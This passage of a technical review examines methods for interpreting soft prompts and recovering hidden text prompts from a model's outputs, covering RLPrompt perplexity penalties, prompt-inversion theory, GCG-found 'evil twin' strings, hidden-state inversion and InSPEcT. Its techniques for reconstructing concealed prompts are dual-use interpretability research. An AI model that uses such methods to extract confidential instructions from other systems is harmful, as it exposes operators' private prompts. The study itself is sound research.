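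### Penalizing perplexity in RLPrompt

After PEZ failed on BoolQ, Patel and colleagues added their penalty to RLPrompt, a reinforcement learning method from Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022). RLPrompt trains a small network to write prompts. The network combines a frozen 82-million-parameter language model, DistilGPT-2, with a small trainable layer. It picks the prompt's tokens one at a time, and the task model's score with the finished prompt is the reward. RLPrompt needs no gradients from the task model, so it can also optimize prompts for models that only accept text.

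With 16 training examples per class and RoBERTa-large, RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven classification datasets, and five-vector soft prompts averaged 69.2%. With so little data, the soft prompts were unreliable, and a good search over text could beat them. But Deng and colleagues say the best prompts are often ungrammatical gibberish.

Patel and colleagues used DistilGPT-2 for the task as well and added the prompt's perplexity to the reward as a penalty. These are their results on SST-2:

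| Sample prompt | Length | What the reward counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role Owner Media Widget profoundly | 5 tokens | accuracy only | 81% |
| Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely | 5 tokens | accuracy, plus perplexity with a weight of 0.01 | 71% |
| Site Style Set Style : | 5 tokens | perplexity only | 50% |
| Platform Offline Remote Student Station Strength … | 15 tokens | accuracy only | 78% |
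| Site Site Site Manager Manager … State State State | 15 tokens | accuracy, plus perplexity with a weight of 0.01 | 69% |
| Options Info Info Info … | 15 tokens | perplexity only | 50% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 points, about a third of the improvement over guessing, without making the prompts easier to understand. Patel and colleagues report that perplexity fell and common English words became more frequent, but that the prompts had little to do with film reviews, changed from one stage of training to the next, and were oddly full of computing terms.

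The last word of the first two prompts may account for much of their performance. Deng and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "profoundly" kept appearing in prompts for sentiment tasks. RLPrompt places the prompt between the review and the label, so the model has to continue "absolutely" with a word like "terrible" or "great". They found that "Absolutely" on its own reached 87.8% on SST-2 with GPT-2 Large. If the last word mattered as much in Patel and colleagues' experiment, the computing terms were mostly filler, and the penalty made them more probable but no more informative.

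They had more success with style transfer, in which the model rewrites a Yelp review in a different style while keeping its content. With a weight of 0.5 on perplexity, the content score fell by only about 10%. Individual words became easier to read, but the prompt as a whole still didn't make sense. With a weight of 1, training reduced perplexity but made no progress on the task. One of their examples of an unintelligible token, "Ggrated", is probably the word "grated", because GPT-2's tokenizer marks a preceding space with a special G.

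### Is there a real trade-off?

Patel and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. Kongsomjit and colleagues repeat this as a finding from "a number of methods", but they cite only Patel and colleagues' paper for it.

The evidence on SST-2 is limited. The prompts trained only for low perplexity weren't trained to do the task, so their 50% accuracy doesn't show how much readability lowers accuracy. That leaves one comparison for each prompt length, on a very small model, with no indication of how much results vary between runs. Patel and colleagues also claim a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, but these experiments can't test that claim because RLPrompt's text is always faithful by their measures.

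Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on Yelp style transfer with GPT-2 XL. They restricted RLPrompt to the 20 most probable tokens at each position, according to GPT-2. The prompts' perplexity fell from 254,000 to 82, and the content score fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The content score with no prompt was 37.4, so the fluent prompts kept 43% of the improvement. One fluent prompt for making reviews positive was "I love my life (".

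In the same experiments, three handwritten prompts averaged 64.2 on content, so some readable prompts work much better than the fluent ones the restricted search found. At least 12 of the 20 points lost therefore came from the search, or from a fluency rule that excluded good instructions, rather than from readability itself. Requiring readable text can't raise the best possible score, but a penalty can guide the search toward better prompts, which is how FluentPrompt's penalty could improve average accuracy.

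Perplexity is also a poor measure of readability because repetitive text can have a low perplexity. Suppose the first token of a 15-token prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second has a probability of 1 in 100. If the remaining 13 tokens repeat the second, the model might give each of them a probability of 0.9. The prompt's perplexity is then about 2.4. An ordinary instruction whose tokens have a typical probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, so the repetitive prompt would receive a much smaller penalty. One of FluentPrompt's prompts, a web address for a page about superheroes, also had a perplexity of 2.4, the lowest of its published examples. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may be a flawed measure.

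A better test would use a model that follows instructions, because otherwise a clear description of the task has little advantage during optimization. It would vary the penalty over many values, repeat each run several times, and report the accuracy of a soft prompt and a good handwritten instruction for comparison. For classification, it would also correct the model's label bias first, so that a prompt couldn't score well just by shifting the balance between the labels. It would measure readability with people, who could read each prompt without seeing the data, identify its task, and predict the model's answers to new examples, including its wrong answers.

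## Recovering a prompt from the outputs it produces

Prompt inversion means recovering a hidden text prompt from the responses a model generates under it. As in the SODA experiments, a correct text exists, so researchers can check the recovered prompt against it.

### What the loss measures

Write p(y | x, s) for the probability that the model gives response y to query x under the prompt s, and s* for the hidden prompt. The obvious approach is to look for the text that makes the observed responses most probable. With unlimited data, that text minimizes

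L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)]

where E is the average over queries x and over responses y that the model generates under s*. This is the prompt-tuning loss, with text in place of trained vectors and the model's own responses in place of correct answers.

Hu and colleagues add and subtract log p(y | x, s*) inside the average, which splits the loss in two:

L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s*)] + E[log p(y | x, s*) − log p(y | x, s)]

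The first term is the entropy of the responses, which measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows the hidden prompt. It is the same for every s. The second term is the KL divergence between the responses under s* and the responses under s, averaged over the queries. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so no text can have a lower loss than the hidden prompt.

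### When only one prompt fits best

The hidden prompt is the only minimizer if no other prompt gives the same responses with the same probabilities. Hu and colleagues argue that this is almost always true. They rely on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that two different token sequences almost surely give different hidden states at the last position of a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for models that generate text from left to right. The hidden state is the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

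The proof relies on a transformer being a very smooth (real-analytic) function of its weights. The squared distance between two prompts' hidden states is then also a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting. For example, if a model had a single weight w and two prompts gave the states w and w², the states would be equal only if w were 0 or 1. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states, so the distance can't be zero everywhere. They also show that a finite number of gradient descent steps can't move randomly initialized weights onto that measure-zero set. A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite input length, so the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

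Different hidden states could still lead to the same output probabilities, because the last steps of the network discard some information. Hu and colleagues handle this case with the same kind of argument. The output probabilities are also real-analytic in the weights, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different outputs.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two that coincided. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits violates the smoothness assumption, but it produced no collisions in their tests either.

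Hu and colleagues note that real data depart from the assumptions of their argument. A researcher has a finite sample of responses instead of the exact average. Many models also don't sample from their full distribution. When Qwen2.5-7B generated its number sequences, it sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens, and only from the top tokens that together held 80% of the probability. A repetition penalty was also applied, and the researchers discarded badly formatted responses. Under these conditions, the hidden prompt may no longer have the lowest loss.

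The theorem also gives no minimum size for the difference between two prompts. It treats any two distinct token sequences as different prompts, even if one paraphrases the other or both are the same sentence tokenized differently.

### A small example

Suppose a model answers a single yes-or-no question, and the hidden prompt, "Be optimistic", makes it answer "yes" 70% of the time. A paraphrase, "Look on the bright side", gives 60%, and a garbled string happens to give 69%.

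| Prompt | Probability of "yes" | Entropy | KL divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be optimistic (hidden) | 70% | 0.6109 | 0 | 0.6109 |
| Garbled string | 69% | 0.6109 | 0.0002 | 0.6111 |
| Look on the bright side | 60% | 0.6109 | 0.0216 | 0.6325 |

Only the hidden prompt minimizes the loss, as the argument implies. But the garbled string has a loss much closer to the minimum than the paraphrase does, because the loss measures differences in behaviour rather than meaning.

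A finite sample can also reverse the order of the first two rows. The garbled string fits better whenever less than about 69.5% of the sampled answers are "yes", which happens 45% of the time with 100 answers and 14% of the time with 10,000. A real search compares many more than three prompts. If it included one string for each whole-number percentage of "yes" answers, the hidden prompt would fit best only when exactly 70 of 100 answers were "yes", or about 9% of the time.

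Restricted sampling can make the hidden prompt harder to recover. If the model always gives its more probable answer, every response is "yes". A prompt such as "Always answer yes", which might raise the probability of "yes" to 99%, then has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.36 for the hidden prompt. More data wouldn't help, because the responses no longer reflect the 70% probability of "yes" under the hidden prompt.

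The example is simpler than real prompt inversion, where responses are long and a researcher can ask many different questions. Each extra token is another chance for two prompts to produce different outputs.

### Near-ties in trained models

In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips. The prompt is a sequence of earlier flips, short enough that every possible prompt can be tried. An ideal predictor of a coin with unknown bias uses only the numbers of heads and tails, so the 32,768 possible prompts of 15 flips produce at most 16 different behaviours.

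An ideal predictor is thus far from injective. A trained network approximates it, so two prompts with the same counts should lead to very similar predictions, though the theorem implies that the predictions are almost surely not identical. Wenliang and colleagues also expect that standard networks won't treat such prompts as exactly equivalent. Language models may likewise have many near-ties, because a model that predicts text well should respond similarly to prompts that carry the same information.

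Wenliang and colleagues also measured how often the best prompt for a finite sample was the true best prompt. In one experiment, they pretrained predictors on two coins, one with 20% heads and one with 70%, and looked for the prompt that best fitted the 70% coin. The true best prompt is all heads, because this shifts the predictions toward the 70% coin fastest. But many other prompts had almost the same loss, and the one that scored best often changed with the sample. Larger samples, up to 10,000 sequences, didn't always make the all-heads prompt more likely to score best. The sequences came from a coin instead of a hidden prompt, but prompt inversion has the same problem when several prompts fit about equally well.

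### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tried to recover real instructions. They had Vicuna-7B generate 100 responses to each of 100 prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for language models. They then used GCG, the token search that tests swaps at all positions, to find a string that made those responses as probable as possible. The prompt is the whole request, with no separate query.

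The search often returned garbled text that reproduced the original behaviour better than a readable guess did. Melamed and colleagues call these strings "evil twins". To get the readable guess, they showed GPT-4 the responses, asked for five short prompts that could have produced them, and picked one at random. They also used this guess as the starting point for a "warm start" search, while a "cold start" search began with arbitrary tokens.

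The table gives the KL divergence from the hidden prompt, so lower is better. The last row is one of the failures.

| Hidden prompt | GPT-4's guess | Warm-start search |
|---|---|---|
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Identify the associations to the following word: eternity. | 12.9 | 3.9 |
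| I started eating healthier. | 41.8 | 23.9 |

Across the 100 prompts, the warm-start search came closer to the hidden prompt than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time. The cold-start search did so only 54% of the time, so much of the warm start's advantage came from its readable starting point. The comparison also favors the searches, because they optimized the same measure used to judge closeness, while GPT-4 received no scores.

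The evil twins match the hidden prompts less closely than their name suggests. A divergence of 3.7 means that a typical response is about 40 times as probable under the hidden prompt as under the twin (e^3.7 ≈ 40, taking a geometric average). Over 100 responses, this is overwhelming evidence for the hidden prompt, which fitted the responses better than the search result in nearly all the comparisons. Unlike the near-ties in the yes-or-no example, the twins could have been rejected using the responses, but the search didn't find anything better.

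However, a divergence of 3.7 over a 100-token response is only 0.037 per token. Two prompts can produce similar text and still be easy to tell apart when there is enough of it.

### What the garbled text contains

Some of the twins are partly readable, although Melamed and colleagues describe them as unintelligible to humans. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". It contains "aerate soil" and also "two ways", because "két" is Hungarian for "two". This twin preserves more of the instruction than GPT-4's grammatical guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out the number and adds a garden.

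A warm start can carry over words from GPT-4's guess, but some cold-start results are also partly readable. For the prompt "When were atomic weapons first used?", the cold-start search found a string that begins with the Spanish for "when", includes "nuclear" and ends with most of a Russian word for "used". A reader might miss this because the words come from several languages. Neither Melamed and colleagues nor later researchers tested how often people could work out the hidden prompt from the garbled text alone.

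Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the text more readable. With a fluency penalty, the search still beat GPT-4's guess 81% of the time, but it lost to the search without a penalty 70% of the time. They also restricted the search to tokens that occur in ordinary English, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens. The search then matched the behaviour just as well without foreign words, but it still produced English fragments rather than proper sentences.

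### Changing the order and the tokens

If the garbled strings work like a bag of keywords, shuffling their tokens should change the model's behaviour less than shuffling an English prompt does. Melamed and colleagues compared the effects of shuffling the original prompts and their garbled twins, and found that the result depended on the model. The original was more sensitive to order than its twin in every or nearly every pair for the Pythia models, and in 97% of pairs for Phi-2. For Vicuna, there was no clear difference. For Mistral-7B, the original was more sensitive in only 25% of pairs, so the twins usually depended more on token order.

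Melamed and colleagues then replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a token that stands for an unknown word. This generally changed the behaviour of the twins more than that of the originals, and almost all replacements had some effect. They conclude that even the strange-looking tokens are important.

Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 substitutes for each token and got more mixed results. Of the tokens left after pruning, 76% had at least one substitute that kept the output exactly the same, and half had no more than 15. Melamed and colleagues' test probably overstates how much depends on each particular token, because an unknown-word token may be unusually disruptive. Rakotonirina and colleagues also used a different measure, the single most probable continuation, which can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change.

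### Transfer between models

Melamed and colleagues also gave the 100 warm-start twins found with Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 rate, on a scale of 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original prompt. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 71 of Vicuna's 100 responses, 75 of Gemini Pro's, 62 of GPT-4's and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's, the only result below 50.

This test is more lenient than the KL measure because a response can answer the question without resembling what Vicuna would have written. Many twins contain the main words of the request, so a capable model could guess what the user wanted. Melamed and colleagues don't report ratings for GPT-4's readable guesses. Those ratings would show whether the garbled strings transfer unusually well or badly.

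In a second test, they searched for twins with seven Pythia models of different sizes and measured each twin's KL divergence on the other six. They report that prompts transfer very well from larger to smaller models but less well in the other direction. Part of this difference arises because they divided the divergence on the new model by the divergence on the source model, and larger models have higher divergences even for their own prompts.

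| Prompts found with | Divergence on Pythia-70M | Divergence on Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 13.3 | 28.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 18.0 | 19.7 |

A fairer baseline is prompts found on the receiving model itself. Against that baseline, transfer raises divergence by fairly similar amounts in both directions, 35% from the large model to the small one and 44% from the small model to the large one.

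### How much of the output the researcher sees

Recovery is much easier for a researcher who can see the model's hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues developed SipIt, which uses the hidden state at every position of the prompt. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt tries candidates for the first token until the state matches, then does the same for each later token. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking about 28 seconds per prompt on average. PEZ recovered none of them, even with more than 100 minutes per prompt. In theory, the last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't offer an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

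Skapars and colleagues measured how much recovery depends on access to the model's scores. They ran SODA on TinyStories-33M with inputs of one to three random tokens and a varying amount of output. The table gives the percentage of inputs recovered exactly.

| Information about each output token | 1 output token | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
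| Score of the most probable token | 1.6% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| 100 highest scores | 91.8% | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 scores | 99.9% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

With text alone, recovery hardly improved after 25 tokens. The text was a single continuation in which the model always chose its most probable token, and different inputs can produce the same continuation. A researcher with many random samples could estimate the probabilities, and recovery would then fall somewhere between the first and last rows. When all the scores were available, more output slightly reduced recovery, probably because the search had only 1,000 steps to minimize a more complicated loss.

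In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a separate model on examples generated by the target model to write the prompt backwards, one token at a time. Sampling from this inverse model gives several different prompts for the same response, and they report that all of them lead to similar responses. This is more direct evidence than the evil twins provide that different texts can have much the same effect.

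Whether the recovered text reveals the instruction's meaning depends partly on how openly the responses reflect it. In Hu and colleagues' test with number sequences, neither GCG's text nor GBDA's ever named the animal, although GCG's closed 47% of the gap in prediction loss between an empty prompt and the true instruction. With a fluency penalty, GCG's text closed only 5% of the gap and still never named the animal. The true instruction had a lower loss than any recovered prompt, so the searches missed better text. In their tests with responses that openly reflected an instruction, several of the same methods recovered related text.

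Searching over vectors is easier than searching over tokens. Melamed and colleagues trained a soft prompt on Pythia-1.4B's responses to a single hidden prompt and found that its divergence from the hidden prompt fell toward zero as they added responses. But the uniqueness argument applies only to token sequences, so two different soft prompts might still produce identical outputs. The argument also assumes that a text prompt generated the data, which isn't true of a soft prompt trained on an ordinary dataset.

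## Asking the model to describe its own soft prompt: InSPEcT and neologism learning

The methods so far look for a text prompt that can replace a soft prompt or a hidden instruction. A description only has to tell a reader what the soft prompt makes the model do. It doesn't have to match the soft prompt vector by vector, or even work well as a prompt. Two groups of researchers have tried to get such descriptions from the frozen model itself.

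### Copying hidden states into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a general way to put hidden states into words. They run a model on a source prompt and copy the hidden state h at position i of layer ℓ. They then run the model on a second text, the target prompt, and overwrite its hidden state at position i* of layer ℓ* with the copy:

h(target, i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(source, i, ℓ))

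The function f can translate the state between two different models. When both runs use the same model, f can leave the state unchanged. The remaining layers process the copy, and the model generates text. If the target prompt is "Tell me facts about X" and the copy is inserted at X, the text should be about whatever the copy represents.

For example, the researchers copied the state at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers. The generated text was first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great, which suggests that the model resolves the name gradually.

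The second run can access the source prompt only through the copy, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. For example, if the copy represents France and the model writes "Paris", the copy may not have contained the name of the capital.

### How InSPEcT works

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, adapted Patchscopes to soft prompts. Their method, InSPEcT, works as follows:

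1. Run the model on a soft prompt of n vectors.
2. Copy the hidden states at all n positions of a source layer.
3. Write a target prompt that contains a few example task descriptions, followed by n placeholders (the letter x).
4. Run the model on the target prompt, and at a target layer replace the hidden states of the placeholders with the copies.
5. Let the model continue the text.

One of the example descriptions is "Identify the political leaning of a text or author: left or right". If the model treats the copied states as another task description, it should continue with a description in the same format. Unlike nearest-token projection, InSPEcT doesn't assume that every vector has its own meaning, because by the source layer each position has taken in information from the positions before it.

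Ramati and colleagues used the five classification tasks from the waywardness experiments and three Llama chat models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts, three at each length of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies during training. They excluded TREC from the reported scores because both its soft prompts and their descriptions were poor.

InSPEcT's descriptions were scored in two ways. The class rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the closest of 8 to 10 reference descriptions, ignoring common words such as "the".

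The best descriptions had a class rate of 1.0 and a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 to 0.9. One soft prompt of 14 vectors, trained on film reviews, produced the description "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt's accuracy rose during training, and longer soft prompts were easier to describe. Ramati and colleagues suggest that each vector in a longer soft prompt encodes fewer features of the task.

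Both measures are lenient. The class rate doesn't penalize wrong additions, and one news description that the paper lists as accurate adds Leisure, Culture and Health to the four correct labels. Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions on a scale of 1 to 4, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ROUGE-1. But of the 36 descriptions with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 or more, half were rated only 2, and just four were rated 4.

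### Descriptions compared with behaviour

Ramati and colleagues tried one description from each of three tasks as a text prompt, although they don't intend the descriptions to replace the soft prompts. The last column shows the accuracy of random guessing, assuming the classes are equally common.

| Task | Description used as the prompt | Soft prompt | Description | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
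| AGNews | World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment | 95% | 8.4% | 25% |
| SST-2 | Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Subj | A definition of "subjective" as based on opinions or feelings | 96% | 62% | 50% |

The AGNews description names all four labels but scores far below chance. It doesn't tell the model to answer with one of the listed words, and Ramati and colleagues note that their descriptions don't always make the model give an explicit label. A person could still guess from the list that the task is to sort news by topic.

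Descriptions can also leave out some of what the soft prompt does. SST-5 has five labels for film reviews, but the descriptions often mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts may not have learned all five levels, and the model did confuse neighbouring ones. But with these soft prompts, the model still labelled 43.1% of the "terrible" reviews correctly, even though that label was missing from the descriptions.

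The label words may appear because training rewards a soft prompt for making exactly those words probable after "Label:". Its hidden states might continue to do so in another prompt, even if they contain nothing like a description of the task. This effect might be stronger in more accurate soft prompts, which would also explain why their descriptions score higher. Some outputs do go beyond the labels, for instance by mentioning sentiment or film reviews. A stricter test would train the soft prompt to answer "A" for positive reviews and "B" for negative ones, then check whether the description still mentions sentiment.

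### Looking for learned biases

An auditor would also want to know how a soft prompt solves its task. Ramati and colleagues tried to find this out using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled, like those in SICK-E, as entailment, contradiction or neither. Some words in SNLI correlate with one of the labels, so a model can learn to rely on them instead of comparing the sentences.

The researchers trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors and replaced the example descriptions with a question about which features the model uses to classify each label. They counted how often the output contained words that an earlier study had linked to particular answers. Early in training, these words became more frequent than in the output for an untrained soft prompt. Two comparison groups, the most common words in the outputs and a random selection of words, became less frequent.

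They also checked whether the words matched the model's errors. Suppose 65% of the examples containing "outside" are entailments, but the model predicts entailment for 70% of them. Its bias for that word is 5 percentage points. When the output mentioned a biased word, the bias was generally positive, whereas it was centred on zero for words the output didn't mention. A sign test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

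This is the best evidence that InSPEcT can reveal more than the name of a task, but it has weaknesses. The p-value overstates the certainty because the test counts saved copies of the same soft prompt as separate observations. Training on SNLI might make many of the dataset's words more frequent in the output, whether or not they correlate with an answer. A comparison with equally common SNLI words that favour no answer would test this. The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor with an unfamiliar dataset would have to pick out the suspicious ones from the output.

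### Did the target prompt or the choice of layers supply the answer?

A model given a list of classification tasks may add another common one, and sentiment analysis is an obvious candidate. One of InSPEcT's eight example tasks, identifying the emotion in a text, is already close to sentiment analysis. Several descriptions of SST-2 soft prompts include "neutral", a label that many other sentiment tasks have but SST-2 doesn't.

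To check for this, Ramati and colleagues repeated the procedure with an empty target prompt and with the nonsense text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". Some news labels still appeared, in lists such as "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!", and one output for a film-review soft prompt was about a positive movie review. So the example tasks can't be the only source of the labels. However, the researchers give only nine outputs from this control, for two tasks and one model, and don't score them.

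The main experiment also provides indirect evidence that the target prompts did not supply the answers by themselves, because the descriptions were worse for poorly trained soft prompts. But the examples can still determine the output. When Kongsomjit and colleagues later applied InSPEcT to a soft prompt trained to classify musical instruments, the output repeatedly included a question about whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text, which is one of the example tasks.

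The choice of layers is a bigger problem. A 32-layer model has 1,024 pairs of source and target layers, and Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most produce nonsense. Ramati and colleagues don't explain how they chose their pairs. The nine control outputs come from nine different pairs.

Searching many pairs for an output that contains the known labels can make chance look like success. Suppose each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right labels without any help from the soft prompt. If the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one success among 1,024 would be

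1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

An auditor who doesn't know the labels can't choose a pair of layers this way. A fair test would choose the layers using some tasks and score the descriptions on others. It would also run the same search on untrained soft prompts to see how often the right labels turn up by chance.

Patchscopes has a similar problem with ordinary text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested it on factual questions, such as the currency of a country named in the source prompt. Under the usual scoring, an answer counts as correct if it appears with any target layer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Patchscopes averaged 38% under this scoring, while the same model scored 64% when it read the source text and the question. With a single source layer and a single target layer, Patchscopes averaged 12%.

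A soft prompt has no source text to read, so this baseline can't be applied directly to InSPEcT. The closest equivalent would be to let the model continue the target prompt without any copied states and score its guesses.

### Teaching the model a new word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search over layers by training a new token that the model can treat as a word. The researchers add this token, called a neologism, to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Each question ends with the sentence "Give me a ___ answer," with the neologism in the blank. Training changes only the neologism's embedding, so the neologism is a soft prompt of one vector inside an ordinary sentence, and the researchers can ask about it in other sentences.

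The neologism learning experiments covered seven traits, including short answers, flattery and incorrect answers, with one neologism trained for each. For each trait, a stronger model answered 700 questions, writing three answers with the trait per question. The training loss rewards Gemma for preferring these answers to its usual ones and for making them more probable than before. Each neologism's embedding started as that of an existing word, which was "accurate" for the three traits that concern length and "single" for the other four.

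Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word and for longer descriptions. They wrote the start of each reply, for example "Ok, ___ responses are characterized by", so that Gemma would answer the question. (When Hu and colleagues asked a model directly to repeat its soft prompt, it often gave a generic instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant".) For the longer descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked 12 questions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the replies into one instruction.

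To test a description, they put it in place of the neologism and measured how strongly the answers to 100 new questions showed the trait. The first three columns of figures give the share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples that was closed. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the long description's gain as a share of the neologism's gain.

| Trait | Neologism | Long description | Best synonym | Retained gain |
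|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% | 108% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% | 105% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 100% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% | 31% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% | 97% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% | 80% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% | 123% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% | 90% |

The long descriptions retained far more than the text prompts did in most earlier experiments. But these traits are easy to put into words, and each description uses several sentences to replace only one vector. Neologisms also worked for more complex topics, such as references to islands, but the paper reports no substitution test for those.

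### Text that works without describing

The description for wrong answers did better than the neologism itself, although it never mentions incorrect answers. Its instructions are to reply with a random word or string of characters, avoid complete sentences and make spelling mistakes. A model scored the answers on how wrong they were, and gibberish can score very highly. A reader of this description would expect nonsense, but the training examples were meant to be factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The description for refusal has a similar fault, because it calls for vague, incomplete replies with odd symbols and does not mention declining to answer or making an excuse.

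Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to a trait but cause it in a model. When they asked Gemma about the neologism for one-sentence answers, it gave "lack" as one synonym. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. It also reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

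The word also works on Gemini, so its effect doesn't depend on Gemma's particular embeddings, though both models come from Google. People might understand the word too, since someone asked for "a lack answer" could guess that something should be missing, but the researchers didn't test this.

Many of the other synonyms probably come from the starting word. The neologism for short answers started at "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The neologism for frequent use of "like" started at "single" and produced "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". For short answers, "accurate" already closed 27% of the gap, compared with 36% for "exact", the first synonym, so much of that synonym's effect may not come from training. Repeating the experiment from several starting words would show which synonyms appear regardless of the starting word.

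The long descriptions may also have come from examples of the trait in Gemma's replies. Every question to Gemma included an instruction to give an answer with the neologism, so the replies often showed the trait as well as describing it. Replies about the flattery word flattered the user, and replies about the "like" word were full of "like". Gemini could have worked out the trait from these examples even if Gemma's explanations were wrong. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like". They also gave Gemini the replies Gemma wrote to nearly the same questions without the neologism. This helps Gemini identify what the new word changed, but doesn't show whether it relied on the explanations or the examples. To test that, they could have given Gemini only Gemma's answers to ordinary questions with the neologism, and compared the resulting instruction with the one based on Gemma's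 explanations.

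## Training a model to translate soft prompts into text

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a language model to describe soft prompts, whereas InSPEcT relies on a model without such training. The researchers fitted soft prompts to many tasks that already had written descriptions, then fine-tuned the model to produce each description from the vectors alone. This translator needs no search over layers, and they could test it on tasks it had not seen.

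### Two collections of tasks

Each training pair consists of a 20-vector soft prompt trained on one dataset and a text that states that dataset's task. Kongsomjit and colleagues built two collections of such pairs, which they call "datasets of datasets".

The first contains about 5,500 synthetic classification tasks. For each task, the researchers drew three random nouns or adjectives from a standard corpus of American English and gave them to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as inspiration. The model wrote five related labels and then 100 sentences for each label. The text paired with each soft prompt is just the list of labels.

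The released data in *Classification DoD* show that some of these tasks are close to unanswerable. One task has the labels "defend", "protect", "shield", "secure" and "safeguard". In its first training sentence, soldiers build a barrier "to shield the city from invaders", and the correct label is "defend". In a task about painkillers, a sentence about sore joints after gardening is labelled "aspirin", although ibuprofen would fit just as well. Many of the soft prompts got fewer than half of the examples right, compared with 20% for guessing.

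The second collection comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. Kongsomjit and colleagues dropped examples longer than 400 tokens and tasks with fewer than 500 examples, which left 539 tasks for training the translator and 96 for validation. Some instructions are longer than 400 words, so they also had the Mistral model write shorter paraphrases that kept the labels and the output format. Training on ten times the original amount of text worked better than training on the original amount or a hundred times as much, and they used that version of the translator in their later experiments.

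### How the translator works

The translator is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that the soft prompts were trained to steer. It receives a soft prompt P at its input, and training minimizes

−Σ log p(yₜ | P, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the written description. At test time the translator gets 20 vectors and no examples from the dataset, so anything specific in its text must come from the vectors or from a guess.

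Kongsomjit and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which keeps each weight matrix W frozen and adds a small trained correction:

W + (α/r) · BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. The model card for the released translator, *General-DoD-translator* by Suryanshg, lists r = 4 and α = 8, with corrections to all seven large matrices in every layer. For this Llama model, that is about 10.5 million trained numbers, or 0.13% of the weights.

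The researchers were surprised that 539 tasks were enough. They suggest that the model already responds to soft prompts and writes English, so training only has to teach it how the two correspond. Consistent with this, training on an eighth of the tasks (about 65) gave translations with an average cosine similarity of 0.383 to the true instructions, and training on all 539 raised it only to 0.427. But we would also expect a small gain if much of the similarity came from writing in the style of an instruction, which takes few examples to learn.

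### Recovering the labels

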